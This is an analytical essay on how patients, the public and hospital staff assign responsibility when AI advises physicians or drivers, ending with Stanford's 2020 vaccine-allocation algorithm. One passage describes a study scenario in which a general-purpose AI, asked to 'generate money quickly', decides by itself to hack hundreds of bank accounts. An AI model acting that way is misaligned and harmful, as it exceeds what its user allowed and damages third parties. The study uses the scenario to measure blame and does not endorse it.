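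Patients disagreed about whether physicians should tell them when they use AI. One compared the physician to a plumber, whose tools he would not ask about. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the physician's opinion. Disclosure affects blame, since patients who do not know that AI was used cannot blame it. Twelve of the 51 survey respondents were unsure whether AI had played a part in their own diagnosis, and if that diagnosis turned out to be wrong, they might think to blame only the physician.

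### How widespread these views are

*Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 interview and focus-group studies covering 528 participants. Thirteen of the studies contributed to a theme on trust and accountability. One patient in an American focus group said, "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool." The patient thought the doctor always has the responsibility to check.

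Yet Hou and colleagues also report widespread worry among patients about unclear accountability. Patients did not know whether the developers, the hospital or the health professionals would be responsible if a system malfunctioned. This is compatible with the tool view, under which a doctor who fails to check is responsible, because that leaves open who is responsible for an error that checking would not have revealed. Patients may also be confident about who should answer for a mistake without knowing who would in practice.

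The reviewers rate their confidence in this theme as high, meaning that they consider it well supported by the studies. The rating does not measure how many patients hold the view, and the reviewers do not count how many participants expressed each view. Most of the studies come from developed regions. The review includes the German focus groups, so it does not independently confirm their findings. It probably counts their 18 patients twice, because it lists two publications from the same project.

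The largest quantitative source is *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Staff handed out questionnaires or displayed them in waiting rooms between February and November 2023, about half of them in radiology departments, so the respondents are not a random sample. Of those who answered a question about a hypothetical AI about as accurate as doctors, 72.9% wanted the AI and physicians to make the diagnosis together, with physicians having the final say. Another 6.6% wanted physicians to diagnose alone, and about a fifth gave the AI equal or greater authority.

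The AI in the question was as accurate as the doctors, so most patients must have had a reason other than accuracy for putting the doctors in charge. They may have wanted a person who could answer for the decision. In another question, 70% chose an accurate system whose reasoning they could follow over a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not. But the survey had no question about why respondents wanted doctors to decide, or about who should be responsible for an error. Some may have doubted that an AI could be as accurate as a doctor.

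Newer figures are scarcer and come from smaller samples. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports on 313 patients of an urban safety-net health system, which treats people regardless of their ability to pay. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 82% stressed oversight by clinicians and 92% stressed transparency. Fewer than half recognised that AI is used to support medical decisions. The questions differ too much from those in the 43-country survey to show a trend, but patients still strongly wanted a human in charge.

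### Trust in the system, the doctor and the hospital

A patient who says "I trust it" may be relying on the system, the doctor who uses it or the hospital that bought it. In the 43-country survey, 43.6% of patients had much or very much trust in an AI to provide accurate information about their diagnosis. Patients in worse health trusted AI less and had more negative views of it in general. Of the 199 respondents in very poor health who gave a general view of AI in medicine, 27% had an extremely negative one, compared with 1% of those in very good health.

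The participants in Germany based their trust in a doctor on training, experience (one mentioned a doctor who had performed about 800 colonoscopies) and a gut feeling about the person. They extended this trust to the AI system. One assumed that a surgeon who offers to use it has had training and is sure that it works. This is reasonable only if the surgeon can know whether it works, and the radiologists in Liège doubted that they could. The doctor may also be using the system because the hospital expects it.

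Patients' comfort with AI also depends on whether a human is present. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, another focus-group study, participants rated their comfort with AI decision support at 3.94 out of 5 on average. They rated their comfort with an AI-generated human giving a new diagnosis in place of the physician at 1.68.

People can have high trust in health care institutions generally but low trust in their use of AI. In Liège, 86% of respondents agreed that health care institutions provide the best quality of care, but only 45% wanted to use AI tools in their own diagnosis, and another 45% were uncertain. Physicians and nurses had invited many of the respondents, so the sample probably over-represented patients who trusted the hospital. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a national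 sample of American adults in mid-2023 about trust in health systems’ use of AI. Malcom, in *Adults don’t trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm*, reports that 65.8% had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to make sure that an AI tool would not harm them. People who trusted their health care system more in general were more likely to expect it to protect them from harm by AI, but knowing more about AI made no difference.

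The institution usually chooses the software, and patients in Germany feared that it might do so to save money. If patients want only the doctor to be responsible, they direct their complaint at the person they trust most rather than at the institution, whose motives they doubt.

### What "only a tool" predicts

Patients say in calm conversation that AI is a tool, but people do not always judge by their stated principles. The 43-country survey provides a small test of this. In one question, 5,758 patients agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. But only 2,601 gave the AI equal or greater authority in the question about diagnosis, and 1,154 skipped that question. So at least 2,000 patients accepted a vital decision by an AI in one answer and put physicians in charge in the other. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since the first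 question described a more accurate system, but they suggest that whether patients apply the principle depends on how the question is worded.

Thai, Tsiandoulas and colleagues (2023) interviewed 28 patients aged 10 to 17 in Toronto for *Perspectives of Youths on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Participants generally thought that AI can be a tool but cannot replace doctors and nurses. They then discussed a story in which the AI may have made a mistake, and they focused on the physician even when they attributed the mistake to the AI. A physician who made a recommendation from the AI's output without seeing the patient in person was described as "lazy", and one 13-year-old spoke of malpractice. Another thought the mistake was not really the AI's fault, because nothing can be perfect.

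These reactions fit the tool view, but the physician in the story was easy to blame because a physician who never examines the patient has plainly neglected a duty. Maria's physician did look at the image. The young patients' comments about Chad don't show whether they would also blame a doctor who had checked carefully and been misled.

A patient who calls the system a tool has in principle ruled out resenting it, but might still resent it after a harmful error. Most of the young patients were more sympathetic towards a physician's mistake than an AI's, and some were more upset by the AI's because they thought an inaccurate system should not be in use. The patients in Liège were also less accepting of errors by AI.

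Focus groups make it easier to hold the doctor responsible rather than the AI. Participants hear one another's answers, some of those in Germany already knew each other, and all were discussing systems that had never harmed them. They could briefly dismiss the AI's responsibility and turn to the doctor's. By contrast, the respondents who judged Maria's missed tumour had to rate the AI's responsibility separately, and on average they assigned it some.

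## A German experiment on responsibility for a cancer diagnosis

When an AI advised Maria's physician, the German respondents gave it an average of 1.78 points out of 6 for moral responsibility, and they gave a colleague in the same role 3.49. Both averages include cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong. Krügel and colleagues note that ethicists traditionally consider it a category mistake to attribute any moral responsibility to an AI.

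The adviser also affected the ratings of the people around it:

| Party | Colleague as adviser | AI as adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 5.02 | 5.22 |
| Adviser | 3.49 | 1.78 |
| Hospital management | 2.70 | 3.10 |
| Colleague's instructors or AI's developers | 1.86 | 2.63 |

Respondents also rated the physician's instructors and Maria. Judging by the reported totals, these two together got about 4 points in each case.

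Participants assigned the physician by far the most responsibility, regardless of who or what gave the advice. They rated the physician's responsibility 0.2 points higher when the adviser was an AI. In a sample of 1,653, that difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small. The physician's rating was already so close to the maximum that it had little room to rise.

These averages include credit as well as blame, because half of the 16 versions end with a correct diagnosis. Respondents gave the physician slightly more responsibility for overruling wrong advice than for following right advice (5.37 against 5.09 when the advice came from an AI, and 5.12 against 4.83 when it came from a colleague). Otherwise, how a correct diagnosis came about made little difference to their ratings.

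### When the physician follows wrong advice

Whether the advice came from an AI or a colleague mattered much more to participants after a wrong diagnosis. A colleague whose wrong advice the physician followed received a responsibility rating of 4.66, almost as high as the physician's (4.97). An AI that gave the same advice received 2.72. The AI's developers received 3.56, compared with 1.97 for the colleague's instructors. The hospital's management received 3.19 when the adviser was an AI and 2.37 when it was a colleague.

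Respondents thus assigned responsibility to the AI's developers and the institution that used it, but little to anyone behind the human colleague. This is reasonable, since a qualified doctor, unlike an image-reading AI, can answer for her own advice. The community health workers in Uttar Pradesh, by contrast, mentioned the company behind their app mainly as someone to call about breakdowns. But the German questionnaire asked about the developers explicitly, so it doesn't show that respondents would have thought of them unprompted.

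When the physician instead overruled correct advice, respondents gave the AI a responsibility rating of 0.87 and its developers 1.14. The AI had done nothing wrong in this case, so the 0.87 roughly indicates how much responsibility respondents assign to an AI simply because it appears in the story and on the questionnaire. Giving wrong advice that the physician followed raised the AI's rating by 1.85 points from this baseline. The same mistake raised a colleague's rating by 2.64 points from a baseline of 2.02. By this measure, respondents treated the AI's error as about 70% as serious as the colleague's.

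Participants' ratings of the physician's responsibility barely changed across these conditions. When the adviser was an AI, they held the physician almost equally responsible for following wrong advice and for overruling right advice. With a colleague as adviser, they held the physician slightly more responsible for overruling right advice (5.23) than for following wrong advice (4.97). Participants therefore did not excuse the physician because of the AI's mistake, which fits the German surgical patient's view that whoever has the decision has the responsibility.

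This does not necessarily make the physician a moral crumple zone. In the story, the physician had to decide whether to follow the advice, which suggests real control. The story leaves out how often the AI had been right before and what the physician saw in the image, so respondents could not tell whether following the advice was sensible or careless.

Respondents assigned responsibility almost identically for a missed tumour and a false alarm. Krügel and colleagues find this noteworthy because one might expect people to value the two errors very differently. The ratings may be similar because respondents judged how responsible each party was for the wrong treatment, not how bad the treatment was, and because the story ends before anyone learns what happened to Maria.

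### Believers in conscious machines

Respondents who believed more strongly that machines may develop consciousness gave more responsibility to the AI, but not to the human colleague. This difference helps rule out a general tendency to choose high numbers on every scale, because people with that tendency would have rated the colleague higher too. Joo likewise found that people who perceive a mind in an AI blame it more and blame the humans involved less.

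Still, the belief may not have produced the ratings. Krügel and colleagues asked about consciousness at the end of the survey, and someone who had just given an AI 4 points may have wanted to sound consistent. The question was also about what machines may become, so a respondent could expect conscious machines in a hundred years and still think that the program reading Maria's scan isn't conscious.

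### The arithmetic of the gap

Krügel and colleagues' main claim is that the public sees a responsibility gap when AI gives the advice. They added up the responsibility ratings for all the humans in each story. After a wrong diagnosis, the humans' ratings totalled 15.77 points when the adviser was a colleague and 13.70 when it was an AI. After a correct diagnosis, the totals were 18.18 and 16.30. Adding the AI's own rating raises the totals with an AI to 15.56 and 18.01, which nearly closes the gap. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people assign the missing responsibility to the AI.

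However, the totals cover different numbers of people. The colleague scenario includes six humans: the physician, the colleague, the hospital's management, the physician's instructors, the colleague's instructors and Maria. The AI scenario includes five, because the AI replaces the colleague and its developers replace the colleague's instructors. After a wrong diagnosis, the average per human is 15.77 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.63 points with a colleague and 13.70 ÷ 5 = 2.74 with an AI. After a correct one, the averages are 3.03 and 3.26. Participants therefore assigned slightly more responsibility per human when the adviser was an AI.

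Comparing averages between the two stories can mislead because they involve different people. After a wrong diagnosis, the colleague was rated 4.66 for responsibility if the physician had followed the advice and 2.02 if not, or about 3.34 overall if the two groups were equally large. Without the colleague, the ratings of the other five humans total about 12.4, compared with 13.7 for the five humans in the AI story. Replacing the colleague with an AI therefore removes about 3.3 points and adds about 1.3 to the other humans, which leaves the reported gap of about 2.

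Part of that 1.3 goes to the developers, who get more than the colleague's instructors do. Excluding both groups leaves the four parties who appear in every version: the physician, the management, the physician's instructors and Maria. Together they get about 10.8 points with a colleague and 11.3 with an AI, so respondents did not hold them less responsible when an AI was involved.

The gap therefore arises mostly because the version with an AI has one fewer human to hold responsible. A story with two human advisers would probably have had an even higher human total, but nobody would say that a hospital with only one adviser had a responsibility gap. The adviser also accounts for nearly all of the difference in the one case where the totals differ even with the AI's points included. When the physician overruled correct advice, all six parties together got 14.67 points with a colleague and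 13.43 with an AI, and the ignored colleague got 1.15 points more than the ignored AI.

Replacing a second doctor with software can still matter to a patient like Maria, because it leaves one fewer person to explain to her what went wrong, apologise and learn from it. Anyone who thinks an AI cannot be a moral agent will also object that it cannot bear the 1.9 points of responsibility respondents gave it after a wrong diagnosis. Krügel and colleagues acknowledge that the responsibility gap depends on whether an AI can be a moral agent, and that it largely closes for anyone who accepts List's idea of responsible AI. But none of this means that the physician, the hospital or the developers are less responsible.

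The experiment also had no version in which the physician worked alone. It compared an AI with a human adviser, which is the right comparison for a hospital that wants to save money on second opinions. It cannot show whether people assign a different amount of responsibility to a physician who used to read scans alone once an AI is added.

### A warning system that people call a tool

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) made a similar comparison with drivers. In their story, a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant that warns of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, but in some versions the assistant is inactive. The 746 participants rated, from −100 to 100, how much they agreed with statements about the driver and the assistant.

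After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Yet participants in every version described the assistant as a tool. Patients in the focus groups also called medical AI a tool, and the driving results suggest that people can hold that view and still consider the tool partly responsible.

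Longin and colleagues then told 194 other people the same story, but with a warning system that did not use AI. These participants did not hold the system more responsible when it was active. The researchers conclude that responsibility is shared only when AI is involved.

The evidence for this is good in the device's case but weaker in the driver's. With the ordinary device, the driver's rating was still 17 points lower when the device was active. Longin and colleagues count this as no effect because they found none with their main statistical model, but their confidence interval for the difference, about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero. People may be a little more lenient with a driver who has any warning system, and somewhat more lenient if it uses AI.

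"Partly responsible" is also a generous description of the AI after a crash. The inactive AI scored 143 points below the driver, whose score could not exceed 100, so it scored at most −43. The active AI scored 47 points higher, or about 4 at most. On average, participants were therefore at best roughly neutral about whether the active AI was responsible, which the German scale could not have shown.

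When the driver avoided the crash, the AI's responsibility rating was about equal to the driver's and 86 points higher than after a crash. Longin and colleagues call this surprising. They had made no prediction about this for an AI adviser, but some earlier research suggested that people would blame more than they praise. However, the AI seems to have given its warning in both cases, with only the driver's response differing, so it earned some credit if the warning worked and little blame if the driver failed to act on it.

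Ratings of Maria's AI followed the same pattern when its advice was right. Participants gave it 1.99 points for responsibility if the physician followed it to a correct diagnosis and 0.87 if the physician overruled it and was wrong. They gave it 2.72 when its own mistake led to the wrong diagnosis, more than it ever got for being right. People therefore seem to judge the AI by what it contributed, and may not be especially generous to it.

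### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Krügel and colleagues explain the gap by saying that part of the total responsibility went to the AI. This implies that responsibility is a fixed sum, so that assigning more to the AI leaves less for humans. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes the related worry that AI systems could become "responsibility shields" by absorbing blame that humans deserve. If responsibility is not a fixed sum, laypeople can blame an AI without blaming any human less.

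Totals in the survey vary too much to support a fixed sum of responsibility, even though 15.56 and 15.77 are similar. When the physician overruled the AI's correct advice, the six parties received 13.43 points in total. The average for all wrong diagnoses with an AI was 15.56, so the total must have been between 17 and 18 when the physician followed wrong advice. Respondents assigned more responsibility in that case, where both the physician and the AI had made a mistake.

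The three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) had 628 participants and covered driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, a human and a machine both acted on their own, and each either broke a norm or kept to it. Participants blamed whichever broke the norm, and blamed humans and machines to a similar degree. In the third study, blaming either one more lowered the blame for the other, so a fault by one could make the other look better.

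Meier and colleagues' finding that humans and machines get similar blame seems to contradict the German result, in which a mistaken colleague got 4.66 points and a mistaken AI 2.72. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a paper on mock jurors, notes that earlier experiments also disagree, and that the direction of the difference depends on what researchers compare. One obvious difference here is that the machines in Meier and colleagues' stories acted autonomously, while Maria's AI only advised.

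When blame shifts between two parties, the total stays the same only if one loses exactly as much as the other gains. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, report numbers that can be used to check this, although their scenario is about a bank.

In the story, a user called Henry Brown asks a general-purpose AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. On average, they gave Brown 49.7 and the AI 73.8, a total of about 123. A different group read a version that added a developer who had failed to test the system's security properly. They gave the developer 82.2, Brown 36.4 and the AI 68.5 on average, a total of about 187.

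Most of the developer's 82 points of blame added to the total rather than coming from Brown and the AI. Brown lost about 13 points and the AI about 5, and only Brown's loss was statistically significant. Together they still had 105 points, whereas a fixed total of 123 would have left them with 41.

The trade-off disappeared in another pair of stories, in which Brown told the AI to break into the bank's accounts. Adding a developer who had known that the AI could help attack banks and released it anyway did not lower anyone else's blame. Brown got 86.8 points without the developer and 87.5 with one, while the AI got 47.5 and 49.2. The developer got 77.8.

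Carro and Lagnado infer that adding a human to the chain changes only how people judge the other humans. Their data do not firmly support this. In the story where Brown's blame fell by 13 points, a direct test did not show that it fell by more than the AI's. The two groups also came from separate rounds of recruitment, with average ages of about 38 and 46. In addition, the new version of the story had Brown leave the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. That should have made him look worse, so adding the developer may have reduced his blame by more than the measured drop.

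Another experiment does not fit the inference well. Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and asked participants to rate each. Brown's blame fell to 28.2, further than it had fallen with the developer, even though no human had been added to the story. Either learning how the AI worked made Brown seem more remote from the crime, or adding a machine to the questionnaire was enough to draw attention away from him.

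The second experiment in *In the loop, out of sync* had 520 participants and used the story of the hospital system that wrongly classes a patient as low priority. The researchers varied whether the system met two conditions for meaningful human control. The system had to respond to the considerations that the people in charge would find decisive, and at least one person had to understand its capabilities, limits and likely effects. When the system failed these conditions, blame shifted towards the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. The ratings of the AI and the nurse did not change significantly.

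Blame is therefore not a fixed sum, but one party's fault can still reduce another's blame, plausibly when it changes how people explain the other's conduct. Knowing that a careless developer released a dangerous system makes Brown's vague request look more innocent, but it doesn't make his order to rob a bank look any better. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick) reports a similar effect with vehicles and soldiers, where people shifted blame to others as the human became less involved in the harm.

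On this account, the AI's mistake does little to excuse Maria's physician, who still examined the image, heard the advice and made the decision. A physician who only signs off a long list of automated results is less involved and might get more sympathy, or might get less for not looking.

### Whether clinicians would take less care

Krügel and colleagues are also concerned about how the gap might affect medicine. They suggest, as a possibility they cannot rule out, that if people assign less responsibility to humans, health care workers may have different incentives and may tolerate wrong diagnoses more easily. Their survey asked members of the public to judge a story and did not measure clinicians' behavior.

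The researchers cite earlier experiments, some of them their own, which suggest that people can escape some punishment by delegating a task to a machine. But a person's incentives depend on the blame they expect to receive themselves, not on the total blame for everyone involved. In the German survey, respondents assigned the physician slightly more responsibility when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. When the advice was wrong and the physician followed it, they also assigned the hospital's management 0.8 points more responsibility with an AI than with a colleague. A physician or manager who had read these results and cared only about avoiding blame would have preferred the colleague.

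The conjecture is more plausible for a physician who would otherwise work alone. In Longin and colleagues' study, participants rated drivers as less responsible when they had an active assistant than when they had none. People might be similarly lenient with physicians, but the German data cannot show whether they would.

Whatever the public thinks, physicians may feel less responsible when several parties are involved in a diagnosis. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* suggests that this could make them less vigilant about AI advice. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, general practice trainees in Germany agreed that they could not transfer medical responsibility to a language model, and they did not accept "The LLM said so" as a justification for a clinical decision. Yet they also described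 feeling relieved when a model supported them, and some worried that it could make doctors feel less responsible.

Several trainees saw that this relief could be misleading. The German public would agree, since it rated the physician's responsibility at about 5 out of 6 whether or not a machine had helped. One trainee could imagine really sharing responsibility with such a system, but only if its manufacturer vouched for its accuracy and accepted legal responsibility for it.

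## The Stanford vaccine algorithm and the blaming of machines

In December 2020, the leaders of Stanford Medicine, a university health system in California, used an algorithm to decide which employees would get their first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. The list included only seven of more than 1,300 residents and fellows. The leaders blamed the algorithm when they explained the list to these trainees. Their explanation was similar to "The LLM said so", which the general practice trainees in Germany rejected as a justification for a clinical decision.

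Residents are medical school graduates training in a hospital, where they rank below all other doctors. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), an article by a ProPublica reporter, reports that Stanford had asked residents that same week to volunteer for intensive care shifts because it expected a surge in COVID-19 cases. Residents complained that the list included senior doctors who were working from home by video call. Residents are medical experts, but medical school teaches little about algorithms, so they judged this one much as other lay users would.

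### The protest

The list came out on Thursday 17 December. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) reports that the chief residents wrote to the leadership that day, saying there was "still no articulated plan" to vaccinate the rest of the residents. They also wrote that, as they understood it, leaders had known of an error in the algorithm since Tuesday and had decided to release the list without revising it.

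On Friday morning, residents protested at the hospital, where managers had invited journalists to photograph the first vaccinations. The Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020) puts the crowd at a few dozen, while The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) puts it at over 200. Tim Morrison, the director of the ambulatory care team, told protesters that "our algorithm" clearly hadn't worked. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that one protester shouted "Algorithms suck!" and another swore at the algorithm.

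Joo (2024) reports in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that the leaders attributed the omission to "very complex algorithms". Karen Hao, who covered the story for *MIT Technology Review*, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that the algorithm was not that complex. She added that researchers had argued over whether a set of rules turned into numbers even counted as an algorithm.

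Stanford changed its plan the same evening. One resident described the result as a "free-for-all", in which she queued 90 minutes for her injection. Stanford then asked department heads to list the people at highest risk, and by Monday night it had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows.

### What the algorithm counted

The algorithm gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, and those with higher scores came first. Some points depended on age, with extra points for people aged 65 or over or 25 or under, and some on guidelines from the state health department. The rest depended on how common COVID-19 was in the employee's role and department, what percentage of tests were positive, and what share of Stanford's tests came from people in that role.

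People wrote all of these rules. The system used no machine learning, so anyone with the rules and the staff records could have calculated the scores in a spreadsheet.

A chief resident explained in an email to colleagues that residents had scored badly because they were young and had no assigned location to enter into the calculation. Residents rotate between units, so a formula that awards points by department suits them poorly. Suppose a 68-year-old doctor sees all patients by video, while a 29-year-old resident works in the emergency department. The older doctor gets points for age and perhaps more for belonging to a department with many COVID-19 cases. The resident gets no points for age because she falls between the age groups that receive them. If she also gets no department points because she has no assigned location, she scores far below the older doctor, although she is the only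 one of the two who meets infected patients.

Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and health policy researcher, looked at the algorithm for the San Francisco Chronicle, whose article ran in Government Technology as *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. He thought it gave too much weight to the risk of falling seriously ill and too little to the risk of infection. Both are reasonable to count, since vaccinating older people first prevents more deaths among those infected, while starting with exposed people prevents more infections. But the formula counted age even for people with little chance of catching the virus at work.

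Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, added that most residents and fellows were among the first 10,000 people in line, but the first delivery had only 5,000 doses. She wrote that the leadership "did not recognize that essentially none would fall in the first wave". On her account, the formula excluded the residents without anyone intending or noticing it.

### Who designed it and who approved it

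Stanford built the algorithm itself. Stanford Health Care's pre-rollout announcement, *With guidance from faculty experts, Stanford Medicine prepares to deploy COVID-19 vaccine*, mentions a vaccine planning committee with at least one member who also advised the federal government on immunisation. OneZero's opinion piece *Black box algorithms shouldn't decide who gets a vaccine* says the hospital allegedly consulted ethicists and infectious disease experts. Reporters for ProPublica, NPR, the Chronicle and The Stanford Daily did not name the people who chose the weights, and Stanford declined to discuss the formula with the Chronicle. An internal medicine resident told The Stanford Daily that residents, senior doctors, program directors and department chairs had all been left out.

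Accounts differ on how the lists were approved. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, said that the lists were "intended for review" and that people had taken them as final once they were published. He declined to comment on whether leaders had known of an error beforehand. The chief residents believed that leaders had known for two days and had let the list stand. In their apology on Friday, the leaders wrote that they "should have acted more swiftly to address the errors", which gives the residents' account some support. A neurology resident told NPR that people had reviewed the results several times, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020).

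On either account, people at Stanford had enough control and knowledge to be responsible. They chose the weights, could have read the list before releasing it, and replaced the method within days once they wanted to. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, described an easy test in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020). Stanford could have emailed staff a link to the tool and let them enter their job, age and level of training, and it would quickly have seen how few residents qualified.

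Matthias's argument about responsibility gaps concerned machines whose makers cannot predict what they will do. Joo presents the incident as an example of such a gap, but Stanford's leaders, who did not foresee the outcome, could have found it by sorting a spreadsheet.

### How a scoring rule became a culprit

The leaders' wording separated the algorithm from the people who had made it. The Hill's *Stanford doctors hold protest over university's vaccine rollout plan* reports that officials wrote in an email that the algorithm had "failed to include trainees despite the best efforts of many leaders" to advocate for them. A reader who knew nothing else would think that the leaders had been unable to change the result, when they could have overruled the algorithm at any time.

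Calling the problem an error in the algorithm also presented a choice as a malfunction. The computer added up the points as instructed, and Ross and Brodwin compare blaming it to blaming a hammer for missing the nail. The residents objected to the weights, which express a judgment about whom to protect first. Sehgal later explained that a hospital that gives more weight to severe illness will favour different workers from one that gives more weight to contact with COVID-19 patients. A committee can give reasons for such priorities, but saying "the algorithm didn't work" gives the residents no reasons to dispute.

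Blaming the algorithm helped the leaders, at least briefly. Obermeyer objected that nobody should design an algorithm and then hide behind an error in it "as if the algorithm has a mind of its own". The residents were not persuaded either. The chief residents wrote of "a human responsibility of oversight over such algorithms", and the neurology resident said that whoever had approved the decisions was responsible. By the end of Friday, the leaders had written that they took "complete responsibility".

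Blaming the algorithm may also have suited some of the protesters. Several residents gave reporters their names, but the Los Angeles Times quoted one who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, and New Hampshire Public Radio quoted one who feared for her future job search. Blaming an algorithm was safer than blaming someone who might later write their references. Joo similarly argues that AI in general is a convenient target because blaming it carries no risk of accusing an innocent person.

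Two other hospital systems in the region relied on people to set vaccine priorities. UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco asked doctors, administrators and experts in ethics and equity to set them, and just over half of its first 896 vaccinated employees were nurses and residents. Kaiser Permanente never considered an algorithm because, one of its leaders said, the decision could be delegated only to its experts. If either group had forgotten the residents, its members would have had to explain the omission themselves instead of blaming an algorithm.

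The formula was still described as a machine after the protest. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, calls the formula "rules-based" but lists its technique as machine learning. An automatic classification in the database names "AI" as the main cause of the risk, while another field on the same page rates the system's autonomy as low.

None of this shows that the protesters considered the algorithm a moral agent. People swear at printers without thinking the printers have wronged them. "Algorithms suck!" could have been a complaint about a bad tool or a way of mocking the explanation the protesters had just heard.

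### Whether people mean that a machine "knew"

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people speak literally when they attribute mental states to a machine. They recruited 513 Americans online to read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with AI that "can make its own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Each of the twelve versions had about 43 readers.

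Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how strongly they agreed that Jarvis "knew" he would pollute the groundwater and "wanted" to. How much they blamed Jarvis depended mainly on whether he knew about the pollution. Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot had only a small effect on blame, no significant effect on how wrong they found the action, and no significant overall effect on their agreement with "knew" or "wanted". Average agreement with "wanted" was low for all three, and stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when Jarvis knew about the harm.

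The participants then saw four statements on one screen: Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, he "knew" he would, he had information that he would, and he was aware that he would. Stuart and Kneer reasoned that people who had been speaking loosely about the robot would now prefer "knew" in quotation marks or the weaker "had information". But the pattern of agreement did not differ significantly between the robot, the company and the human, so the researchers concluded that people really do attribute knowledge to robots.

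This conclusion is stronger than the test allows. In the versions where Jarvis had knowledge, the story included the sentence "Jarvis knows this", so participants who agreed that the robot knew may simply have been repeating what they had read. They also rated each statement separately, so someone who thinks a robot knows things only in the sense of storing information could agree with all four without contradiction. Making participants choose one statement would have been a better test. Stuart and Kneer also offered these alternatives only for "knew", so their experiment does not show whether people mean it literally when they say a machine "wanted" something.

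Most surprisingly, when Jarvis knew about the pollution, participants blamed the robot less if people fell ill than if nobody did. They did not do this with the human or the company. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want a human to answer for the damage, so they play down the robot's guilt. If they are right, an AI would be less useful as a scapegoat after people had been harmed, which is when its owners would most need one.

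Stanford's residents reacted in roughly this way when they turned from the algorithm to the people who had approved the list. But the experimental evidence is thin. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and the corresponding difference for a robot that did not know about the pollution was not significant.

### Whether a mind in the machine lowers blame for humans

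Joo tested whether perceiving a mind in an AI, meaning a capacity to think and plan or to feel, leads people to blame the AI more and the humans around it less. Joo calls this reduction in blame for humans scapegoating. Blaming an algorithm would protect leaders only if it had this effect.

In the first study, each of 180 participants read three of five stories based on real incidents. One of the five was about an AI that favours high-status staff when distributing COVID-19 vaccines. Participants rated the AI's mind from 1 to 7 and divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned under 8% to the AI, about 40% to the programmer and about 35% to the company.

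Participants who thought the AI had more of a mind assigned it more responsibility. The correlations were 0.36 for thinking and planning and 0.39 for feeling. Each additional point of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 points less for the company. These results are correlational, so blaming the AI may have shaped how participants described it, as may also be true of the German respondents who expected conscious machines.

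Joo therefore varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have in two experiments. In the first, with 163 participants, half of the stories gave the AI a name and a personality. In the vaccine story, the AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. The other version described only an AI-powered program. Participants rated each party's fault separately on a scale from 1 to 7.

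In the second experiment, 101 participants were given a story about an AI that shows violent videos to a three-year-old. One version called the AI Tony and described it as a fun-loving guitar player who "can make intentional decisions". This time the story explained what the humans had done, including an "AI management team" that made the final decisions about videos with the algorithm. Participants again had to divide 100%.

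| Party | Fault from 1 to 7: plain AI | Fault from 1 to 7: AI with a personality | Share of 100%: plain AI | Share of 100%: AI with a personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| AI management team | – | – | 31.0% | 30.1% |

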